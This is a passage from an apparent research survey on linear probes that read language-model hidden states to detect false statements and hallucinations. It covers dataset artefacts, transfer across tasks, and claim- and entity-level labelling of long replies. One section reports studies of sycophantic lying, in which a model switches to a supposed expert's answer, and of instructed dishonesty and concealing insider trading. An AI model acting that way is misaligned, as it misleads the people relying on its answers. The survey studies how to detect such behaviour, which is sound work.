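where t is 1 for a true statement, −1 for a false one and 0 for an invented one, and k is 1 for invented names and 0 for real ones. The probe's score is then

w·h + b = (w·m + b) + t(w·u) + k(w·v)

In training, k is always 0, so the training data don't constrain w·v. Suppose the first term is 0, w·u is 2 and w·v is 3. True statements then score 2, false ones −2 and invented ones 3, so the probe rates the invented statements as more likely to be true than the true ones.

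Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did much better with a probe that combines separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which is evidence against a single truth axis. But the "neither" class may be partly a quirk of the data, since invented names like "Staakess" could stand out by their spelling alone. The researchers say such names need further validation as a stand-in for missing knowledge.

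They also tested whether the model uses the truth direction. They added it to the hidden state just before a statement's last word and compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random one. The two effects differed, and the gap was larger for their own probe's direction than for the difference-of-means direction. However, a random word is usually implausible as well as wrong, so the direction may affect plausibility rather than truth. Comparing the correct country with an incorrect one would have been a better test.

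### Quirks that survive in benchmarks

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examines how much the way benchmarks are built explains published results. It runs 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B and a few of them on 11 other models. Four of its six datasets supply the right and wrong answers, while the other two use freely generated answers that people or another model labelled afterwards.

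Their text control uses no language model. It measures how much the words of a hallucinated answer overlap with those of the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. The table compares it with two probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One is a linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which uses the last token at a single layer. The other is their own method, DRIFT, which applies logistic regression to the differences between hidden states at four upper layers.

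| Dataset | Answers | Text control | Last-token probe | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Supplied | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal questions | Supplied | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu (medical) | Supplied | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Supplied | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | Generated | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | Generated | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The most direct evidence that the signal can reflect quirks of the test data comes from HaluEval. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu replaced its supplied answers with generated ones, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Similarly, in the earlier experiments, directions derived from paired answers failed on the model's own text.

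The text control is weaker evidence. It uses the reference answer, which a detector doesn't have, and a right answer resembles the reference almost by definition, so a high score doesn't show that the answer alone contains a cue that a probe could use. On the legal and medical questions, the control scored 0.89 and 0.71, but both probes were close to chance. Namjoo and colleagues' surface-feature classifier is a fairer control. It separated HaluEval's answers almost perfectly, so the case against that dataset doesn't depend on the text control. On TruthfulQA, the classifier was not far behind the better of these two probes, though the two tests may have used different answer pairs.

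Hussain and Kantarcioglu present HaluBench as a dataset where probes succeed without such cues. But they report a score of about 0.50 for the text control on HaluBench in one place and 0.77 in another, so it is unclear whether the cues are absent. They also state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their full results include 0.78 and 0.39. Both probes failed on RAGTruth, but this is weak evidence about whether they track factual truth, because the errors in RAGTruth are conflicts with a supplied source.

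### Plausible errors and the model's own sentences

Removing quirks from the test data requires wrong answers that look like right ones. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of producing them. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got nearly the same results, including the 83% accuracy at the best layer of Llama 2 7B.

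Many of the original false statements were implausible because Azaria and Mitchell had swapped in random table entries. Servedio and colleagues replaced them with false statements the model found likely. They measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PP = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability. For each fact, they filled the template with every alternative in the table. They dropped the fact if the true version was not among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, reasoning that the model probably hadn't learned it. Otherwise, they drew a false version from those whose perplexity was less than 10% above the true version's. For tantalum, whose chemical symbol is Ta, this changed the false answer from Cs to Tm.

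A probe trained on the original data classified 74% of the new statements correctly, and one trained on the new data classified 77% correctly. The false statements often had a higher probability than the true ones, so the probe can't have relied on low probability alone. This is some of the better evidence that the signal is not just a quirk of the test data. It is compatible with both truth and recall, because a probe could succeed by detecting whether a statement agrees with what the model has stored, and some of what the model has stored may be false.

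For the harder test, Servedio and colleagues had the models write the statements. They sampled ten full-sentence answers to each TriviaQA question and used GPT-4o mini to grade them. They kept only questions that the model got right about half the time, which left nearly 5,000 sentences for Llama 2 7B. Typical examples are "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". Right and wrong sentences came from the same model and answered the same questions, so neither the writer's style nor the question's difficulty could distinguish them.

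The probe was trained on such sentences and tested on questions from a quiz website left out of training. It averaged 56% to 59% accuracy on Llama 2 7B, depending on the layer, and 56% to 58% on OPT-6.7b. Guessing would give about 50%, and adjusting the threshold did not help. Results on two other question sets were similar.

This result counts against the idea that hidden states represent truth in a form that probes can easily read. It also conflicts with the experiments in the previous section, in which probes often picked the right answer from several answers to the same question. Those experiments used newer models and a wider range of questions, and their probes had access to the question, whereas Servedio and colleagues' dataset contains only the answer sentences. Marking errors by GPT-4o mini could also have lowered the accuracy.

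The choice of questions may matter most. Servedio and colleagues assume that a model that answers a question correctly half the time knows the fact but tends to hallucinate. But the model may have two candidate answers and no basis for choosing between them, in which case even a perfect detector of what it knows would do no better than chance.

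## Transfer between short-answer tasks

In everyday use, a detector has to handle questions unlike those in its training data. If a model represents truth the same way across tasks, a probe trained on trivia should also work on arithmetic or medicine. If each task has its own truthfulness direction, someone has to label examples for every task, and a probe's score on one dataset is a poor predictor of its score on another. Researchers have defended both views. More recently, some have proposed that hidden states contain some directions that work on many tasks and others that work on only one.

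### The case for one direction

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, began with a failure. With Llama 2-Chat 7B, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly, but it averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They suspected that the training data were too narrow, so they collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 of these types and tested them on the eight datasets from the other three: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion. (The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token instead of a layer's full hidden state.)

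| Accuracy on unseen task types | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SciQ | Average of all eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 58.5% | 71.9% | 82.6% | 70.5% |
| Logistic regression | 63.9% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 56.8% | 69.9% | 81.7% | 64.8% |
| Answer probability | 57.6% | 69.0% | 68.1% | 60.9% |

Varied training data raised the average from 54% to about 70%. On Mistral 7B, the difference of means averaged 77%, compared with 64% for the better of the two baselines. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each. Liu and colleagues took these results as support for a universal boundary between true and false.

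Most of the average lead for the difference of means came from summaries and story endings. On the three short-answer datasets in the table, it beat the better baseline by only one or two percentage points. The answers also came from the datasets. GPT-3.5 wrote the false texts for one of the training datasets, and GPT-4 wrote the false answers for TriviaQA, which was in the test set. A probe that had learned to recognise false text written by GPT models could do well on both.

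Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, instead trained probes only on simple true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and then tested them on questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes did better than chance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and on the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions. On MMLU, they generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU. They also transferred to answers and summaries based on a supplied text, which involve the second meaning of hallucination.

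Bao and colleagues argue that a consistent truth direction appears only in capable models. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B and on all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. However, a probe counted as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5, so it could succeed by doing only slightly better than chance.

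Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter TriviaQA answers, keeping only those it rated more likely true than false. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.3% to 64.1%. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, which implies that it kept about 93% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. This is a weak filter, but it is better than the result in Lee and colleagues' pilot, where a direction from paired answers did no better than guessing on generated ones. Bao and colleagues did not check whether output probabilities would have filtered the answers just as well.

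### The case for separate directions

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on all ten, which gave a ten-by-ten table of AUROCs for each model. In the table for Mistral 7B Instruct, most values were above 0.5, which might suggest a general truthfulness direction.

However, the scoring made such values almost inevitable. Orgad and colleagues recorded the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC because a direction might be reversed in another dataset. An AUROC of 0.35 therefore counts as 0.65. No value can fall below 0.5, and even random directions will usually score slightly above it.

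The conclusion about transfer depends on subtracting the AUROC of the strongest output-probability baseline tested, the lowest token score within the exact answer, from the probe's AUROC. Suppose a probe trained on film roles scores 0.70 on TriviaQA. It falls 0.05 below the baseline, which reaches 0.75 without any training, even though 0.70 alone would suggest successful transfer. On WinoBias, where the baseline reaches only 0.53, the same 0.70 would be a gain of 0.17.

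After the subtraction, little transfer remained except between datasets that require similar skills. It remained among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film roles, which all test recall of facts, and among WinoBias, Winogrande and a language-inference dataset, which test common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" ways of representing truthfulness. They could not explain why transfer between TriviaQA and a mathematics dataset was asymmetric.

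The subtraction shows whether a transferred probe is more useful than a baseline that requires no probe, but it is weaker evidence about what the probe detects. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.70 and the baseline has 0.75, the difference is −0.05 whether they catch the same errors or largely different ones. A partial correlation, or a detector that combines the two scores, could distinguish these cases. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the transfer "likely arises" from information already in the output, but the table alone can't establish this.

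#### Angles between directions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) looked for a geometric explanation of how well probes transfer. They trained linear probes on the models' own answers to seven datasets, using Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for their main results. Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but not to or from biology questions or mathematics problems. The directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. Probes with lower cosine similarity tended to lose more AUROC on each other's datasets, with a correlation of 0.59.

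"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these results. A cosine of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees, whereas random directions in a space this large are almost exactly at right angles. (With difference-of-means directions for science questions, exam questions and TruthfulQA, Armstrong and colleagues found smaller cosines, below 0.15 in two of three small models.)

Azizian and colleagues found stronger evidence by holding out each of seven datasets in turn and training a probe on the other six. The probe always did substantially worse on the held-out dataset than one trained on that dataset. A mixture of 16 small nonlinear networks did no better. They also used labelled answers from the held-out dataset to find the best weighted sum of the other six directions, but this still did worse than the dataset's own probe. So part of each dataset's direction lies outside the space that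 the other six span.

Such failures also make thresholds unreliable. On datasets left out of training, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and in a fifth of the tests they accepted 69% or more. Setting the threshold more cautiously reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

These results conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than the two titles suggest. Liu and colleagues' logistic regression probe was also more accurate when its training data included the test datasets (79%) than when it didn't (69%). Their probes were trained on 41 datasets rather than six, which may explain why the probes still transferred to a useful degree.

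Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams) and tested them on the third. Linear probes had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.57, and the paper's extended probes had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.63. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained a small neural network on internal features of answers to TruthfulQA in English and tested it on an Arabic translation. Its AUROC ranged from 0.78 with Phi-4-mini to 0.43 with Silma, a model optimised for Arabic.

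### A spectrum from general to specific

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides have drawn conclusions that don't follow. A probe may fail on a new task even though a general direction exists, because its training data didn't reveal that direction. And even when a probe transfers well, there may be other directions that work on only one task. They propose that the same hidden states contain directions of every degree of generality.

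To test this, they built datasets for five types of truth:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from a = b and b = c
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical, such as whether a described action is wrong

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each type except the ethical one, and half of them were false. Some false statements contained "not", some changed a number and others substituted a wrong name. In the main experiments, the researchers presented each statement to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the model's own reply and averaged the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens of the reply.

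Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type of truth it was trained on, and probes transferred well among the five types. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical statements. However, the statements were mostly simple, and all but the ethical ones came from a single source.

#### Sycophantic answers

The probes failed on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. They asked the model science questions from MMLU, then asked the same questions again with a short biography of a supposed expert who favoured a particular option. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. In the honest control, the question and biography were the same, but the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

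Probes trained on the five truth types scored about 0.55 on these answers. The answers are labelled for honesty, which can differ from correctness because the model may switch from a wrong answer to a right one. But the results were much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so that every switch produced a false answer. Question difficulty may also contribute to the low score, as exam questions are much harder than statements about triangles. Testing the probes on ordinary right and wrong answers to the same questions would help separate the two explanations.

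Training a base model into a chat assistant seems to widen the gap. Probes trained on the non-ethical truth types reached 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama's 70B and 8B models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether the change in geometry causes the change in behaviour. In the Qwen models, the effect appeared only when they trained the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights.

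Transfer also failed from a dataset in which the model is instructed to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement breaks that instruction, so it counts as the lie. A probe trained on these reversed labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five truth types. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, so the probe had learned a good deal about literal truth, but with the opposite label.

#### Training on everything at once

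A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even where a probe trained on one dataset fails on another.

Whether a general truthfulness direction exists depends on what counts as general. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. In one domain, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). In another, true statements are at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). The best directions for the two domains are at right angles, and each has an AUROC of 0.5 on the other domain. Their sum, (1, 1), separates true from false perfectly in both domains, with scores of 1 and −1. Joint training would find this direction even though the domains share no truth signal.

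Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many such sums. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets performed about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes, which is consistent with this explanation. Ying and colleagues also raise the possibility that their general directions are combinations of specific ones. The distinction makes little practical difference when every monitored task is in the training data, but on a new task, only a signal that the tasks share can be expected to help.

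### Why ordinary cosine can mislead

Ying and colleagues also question the use of cosines to decide whether two probes detect the same thing. Cosine similarity treats all dimensions alike, but hidden states vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. A disagreement between two probes in a dimension where the data barely vary has almost no effect on their scores. Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes this into account by using Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

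cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Suppose the first of two numbers has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. Let the two probes have directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is

(1 − 9)/10 = −0.8

which suggests that they are close to opposites. Their Mahalanobis cosine is

(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−3)) / (100 + 9) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

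The second figure better describes how the probes behave. A typical hidden state such as (10, 1) scores 13 with one probe and 7 with the other, while (−10, 1) scores −7 and −13. The probes usually agree because the first number varies much more than the second.

Across pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work, but much of the relationship follows from the definition of Mahalanobis cosine, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The target dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well.

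The link is even tighter if the target's own probe comes from linear discriminant analysis, so that w_B = Σ⁻¹δ. (Using the overall covariance here instead of the within-class covariance leaves the direction unchanged.) The formula then becomes

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·δ / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ))

The numerator is the gap between the two classes' average scores on the transferred probe, and the first square root is the spread of that probe's scores. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the two curves have equal spread, the ratio of the gap to the spread determines the AUROC. The second square root is the same for every probe tested on that dataset.

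Mahalanobis cosine also requires labels from the target dataset, since w_B is the probe trained on it. Anyone who has those labels can test the transferred probe directly, so the measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Its main value is as a caution against treating low ordinary cosines as evidence for separate truth directions, as several papers have done. It doesn't cast doubt on the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured by testing probes on datasets left out of training.

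### Erasing and adding directions

Ying and colleagues looked for both domain-general and domain-specific directions by removing information from the hidden states step by step. They trained a probe on all domains, removed each hidden state's component along the probe's direction, and trained another probe on what remained. Repeating this gave several orthogonal directions, each of which worked across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a benchmark about concealing insider trading.

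After deleting these general directions, and others that worked for some groups of domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. The resulting directions were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. Directions specific to one dataset therefore exist, but they need not represent a specific kind of truth. For example, a pattern in the false statements Gemini wrote about fiction would also produce a direction that works only on fiction.

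To look for truth directions shared by some domains but not all, the researchers used LEACE to remove all linear information about truth in one domain, then trained new probes on the other domains. The new probes were still nearly perfect on the domains they were trained on and, as LEACE guarantees, fell to chance on the erased domain. They also failed on some of the remaining domains while still transferring well to others. The erased information must therefore have supported transfer between some domains and not others, which is hard to explain if there is either a single truth direction or a completely separate one for each domain.

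#### Steering with general and specific directions

None of this shows that the model uses the directions when it answers. For that, Ying and colleagues turned to Llama 3.1 8B and a verified version of SimpleQA with about 1,000 questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type taken from another question, such as one person's name with another's. They then added a truth direction to the model's computation at layer 15 and measured the change in

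log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These are small effects, equivalent to raising the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5% and lowering them by about 7%. The specific directions helped most when the model already strongly favoured the right answer and had very little effect when it favoured the wrong one, so they did not correct errors.

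Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be suitable for monitoring but not for changing what a model writes. A narrower explanation is that their general direction included a component from the sycophancy data, which has little to do with SimpleQA. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered the difference more than the general one did. A general direction computed without sycophantic answers might have behaved differently.

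### What a failed transfer shows

When a probe fails on a new task, the hidden states may still contain information about correctness on that task, which a probe trained on different data or at a different layer might detect. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its AUROC was only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain much of the information, but along a different direction.

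Whether a probe transfers can also depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from layer 4 onwards these were almost perfect on new statements of that kind. On negated statements, the same probes had AUROCs near 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they transferred well. Researchers who tested only one early layer would have concluded that affirmative and negated statements have opposite truth directions.

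Transfer also depends on the prompt. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to factual statements when the model simply read them, but its AUROC on those statements averaged 0.96 when the prompt included an instruction to judge each one.

A little algebra shows how a probe can fail even though a shared direction exists. Let u and v be vectors of length 1 at right angles. Suppose the difference between true and false statements is u + 2v for affirmative statements and u − 2v for negated ones. A probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction u + 2v. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is

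(u + 2v)·(u − 2v) = 1 − 4 = −3

so it gets them the wrong way round. The average of the two directions is u, which gives a gap of 1 in both cases. Here, joint training recovers a truth signal that really is shared, because the parts that depend on negation cancel. The early layers in Poulis and colleagues' experiment look much like this. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the one that doesn't reverse explained about 10%.

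Wording can cause the same kind of reversal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this in Marks and Tegmark's experiments on Llama 2 by training a classifier on the words alone and testing it on the same transfer as the probe. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the classifier got every test statement wrong, as it would if it had learned that a high first number makes a statement true. The probe on the 13B model was right only 7% of the time, so it may have relied on a similar cue, while the probe on the 70B model was right 55% of the time. But wording can't explain the probes' earlier success in transferring from both kinds of comparison to statements about Spanish words, because the word classifier scored only 49% there.

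Joint training can work both when tasks share a truth signal and when a probe merely adds up separate ones. Testing the probe on a type of task left out of training can distinguish these cases, because only a shared signal should carry over. The results so far are mixed: accuracy was about 70% after training on 41 datasets, performance fell substantially after training on six, and AUROCs were not far above 0.5 after training on two. Finding a shared direction may require very varied training data. Transfer between datasets that test recall of facts is usually good enough to be useful, but a probe trained on trivia needs new labelled examples before anyone relies on it for mathematics or medicine.

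## Labelling and probing long outputs

Researchers can mark short answers right or wrong and train a probe on those labels. A long output may mix dozens of true and false claims, so one label for the whole output doesn't show which claims are false.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) gives each long reply a single label, which can hide how many of its details are true. It counts a reply as hallucinated if at least 10% of its labelled names, dates and other details lack support. In replies from two Llama models, the median number of labelled details is 13 or 14. A reply with 14 details counts as correct if one is false (7%) but as hallucinated if two are false (14%), even though the other twelve are true.

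Labelling a reply as wrong if it contains any error doesn't work either. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 12B write detailed factual replies with about 65 checkable details each, and 23% of the details were unsupported. If errors were independent, the chance of a reply with none would be 0.77^65, less than one in 20 million. Nearly every reply would be labelled wrong, so a probe would have almost no error-free replies to train on.

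The labels therefore have to apply to parts of the text. In 2025, Obeso and colleagues labelled single details in the model's original text, while Han and colleagues split the text into claims, had another model rewrite them, and labelled each one.

### From prompt to entity labels

Obeso and colleagues label entities, their term for names, dates, places, numbers, citations and similar details. Fact-checking systems usually rewrite a text as a list of claims, which no longer line up with the tokens the model produced. An entity occupies a specific run of those tokens, so each token in the run can be given the entity's label.

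The LongFact prompts often drew vague replies, so the researchers built a set about ten times as large, LongFact++. A language model proposed 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and 20 questions on each. The researchers added requests for biographies, for research summaries with references, and for facts about landmark court cases, because models often refused to describe less famous ones. Every prompt ended with a request for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible.

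Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each reply and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Its instructions required each entity to be both real and correct in its context. The researchers discarded any entity that did not match the reply word for word, because Claude sometimes hallucinated too and objected to statements that were not in the reply.

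They counted "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated. A true detail that a web search can't confirm therefore has the same label as an invented one.

The probe is linear and scores every token using a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

### The span-maximum loss

An annotated entity is often longer than the error. If the year in "born in 2002" is wrong, the annotator may mark the whole phrase, although only "02" is false. Training the probe to give every token in the phrase a high score would make it treat "born" and "in" as signs of error.

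Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two terms. With BCE(y, p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], the loss is

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max of pᵢ over the tokens in s)

The first sum covers all tokens i, and the second covers the annotated spans s. The label y is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported, and tokens outside any span are also labelled 0. The weight wᵢ is 10 inside a span and 1 outside, because far more tokens are outside the spans than inside them.

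Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of "born in 2002" the scores below. The last two columns show the loss without the factor of 10.

| Token | Score | Loss if the year is false | Loss if the year is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| in | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 02 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Sum of the token terms | | 6.32 | 2.74 |
| Span-maximum term | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

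If the year is false, this probe has behaved as desired, but the token terms add up to 6.32, nearly all from the three harmless tokens. The span-maximum term is only 0.11 because one high score is enough to keep it small. If the year is true, the same high score makes the span-maximum term large, so the term is small for a supported span only when every token scores low.

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The token terms initially provide a training signal at every position, and the maximum later lets the probe focus on the most informative token. At ω = 1, tokens outside the spans no longer affect the loss.

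The informative token isn't always the last one. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports Snel and Oh's finding that next-token entropy detects the first token of a hallucinated span fairly well (AUROC near 0.8) but barely detects later ones. Taking the maximum over tokens works wherever the signal is.

### Detection results

Obeso and colleagues tested two versions of the probe. The linear probe leaves the language model unchanged. For the adapter probe, they also trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights in the layers up to the probe. For their two main models, they trained the probes on about 25,000 labelled replies, including trivia answers and text written by other models.

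These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with recall at a 10% false-positive rate in brackets:

| Test set | Linear probe | Adapter probe | Semantic entropy | Best token-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) | 0.71 (39%) | 0.71 (30%) |
| HealthBench, held out | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.65 (24%) |
| MATH, held out | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) | 0.79 (40%) | 0.78 (43%) |
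| TriviaQA | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) | 0.81 (55%) | 0.84 (55%) |

The linear probe's 0.87 on LongFact is more relevant than the adapters' 0.90 to whether the model "knows", because the linear probe uses the model's ordinary hidden states. The adapters change those states, so their score partly reflects what the model can learn to compute with extra training. The linear probe performed similarly on LongFact with other models, scoring 0.85 with Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.82 and 0.85 with models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral.

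HealthBench contains medical questions that were not used in training. The probes did as well there as on LongFact, while the other methods did worse. However, the test is not entirely new, because the training prompts included medical topics and the same annotator supplied the labels.

MATH is further from the training data. Its solutions contain no annotated entities, so Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the highest score of any token in it and tested whether this score predicted a wrong final answer. A maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens, and harder problems usually need longer solutions, so length could account for part of the 0.86, but not all of it, because the token-probability scores also used the maximum and reached only 0.78. The advantage also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored slightly higher on MATH (0.852) than the linear probe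 (0.845).

The rival methods may have been at a disadvantage on long text. For semantic entropy, the researchers cut the reply off just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. After "She was born in", the continuations may differ because the model is unsure of the year, or because some give a year and others a city. Trivia questions rarely leave that choice open. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, next-token entropy scored 0.94 and beat the linear probe's 0.92.

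The TriviaQA test was also easier than usual because it included only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times, which leaves out the uncertain cases.

Obeso and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a sentence in their reply contained a hallucination. The AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long replies, and fine-tuning the models helped only slightly. On long replies, then, a probe detects these models' errors much better than asking the models does.

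### How good the labels are

The detection scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, so their value depends on how accurate those labels are. In one of two checks by Obeso and colleagues, a person independently researched 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few entities, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

For the other check, they took passages from Wikipedia, had a language model rephrase them, and planted 904 factual errors in 100 of the resulting texts. The annotator found 729 (80.6%) of the errors. It also labelled 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated.

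The annotator correctly labelled every planted error it marked as an entity, and the 175 it missed were all ones it had not marked. The adapter probe is evaluated only on marked entities, so its 72% recall is a share of the errors the annotator found. If the annotator finds about four fifths of the errors in real replies, as it did with planted errors, the probe's recall on the remaining fifth is unknown.

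The false alarms allow a rough check on the AUROCs. Suppose 20 of 100 marked entities are really false. The annotator labels all 20 as hallucinated, along with about 13 of the 80 true ones, so about two in five of its "hallucinated" labels are wrong. A perfect detector of truth would rank the 20 false entities above everything labelled "Supported", but it would rank the 13 mislabelled ones no better than chance. Its AUROC against these labels would be

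(20 × 1 + 12.6 × 0.5) / 32.6 ≈ 0.81

With 30 false entities out of 100, the figure would be 0.87, but the adapter probe scored 0.90. Unless false details are more common than this, either the annotator makes fewer mistakes on real replies than in the audit, or the probe predicts some of those mistakes. The second explanation is plausible because an obscure but true detail is hard to confirm by web search and probably unfamiliar to the model. If the annotator labels such a detail false, a probe that detects unfamiliarity would be scored as correct for flagging it.

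As a further check, Obeso and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, label 224 replies. With its labels, the probes' AUROCs rose by about 0.01. The scores don't depend on one annotator, although the two models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

### Splitting the text into claims

*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band et al., 2025) labels whole claims instead. A model first writes a reply of up to 512 tokens. A second model, GPT-4o mini, then splits the reply into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and rewrites them to make sense on their own. For example, in a biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin, "He is a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences" is rewritten to include his full name.

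The researchers then feed each rewritten claim to a language model, without the rest of the reply, and apply a probe to the hidden state at the claim's last token. The probe gave the Vovin claim, which was false, a 48% probability of being true. The helper model also records which words of the reply each claim came from, so the score can appear as a highlight in the original text. The training labels come from automated fact-checkers that search Wikipedia or the web.

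Han and colleagues trained the probes on claims from LongFact replies and tested them on biographies of 30 people. The AUROC was 0.726 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.736 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.745 for the 70B model and 0.758 for the 405B model. The largest model is 135 times the size of the smallest, but its AUROC is only 0.03 higher. Part of the difficulty is the change of subject, since in a separate comparison with the 8B model, a probe scored about 0.80 on new LongFact claims and 0.75 on biographies.

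The choice of token matters here too. With the 8B model, probes on LongFact claims scored 0.55 at the first token, 0.77 at the second-last and 0.80 at the last. The first token is often part of a name, and at that point the model has not yet processed the rest of the claim.

The probe's main advantage is that it takes less computation. The best rival methods draw up to ten extra replies from the model and check how often each claim recurs. On the 405B model, the probe performed about as well with roughly a hundredth of the computation. Unlike the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues, it still needs the helper model to split and rewrite the text.

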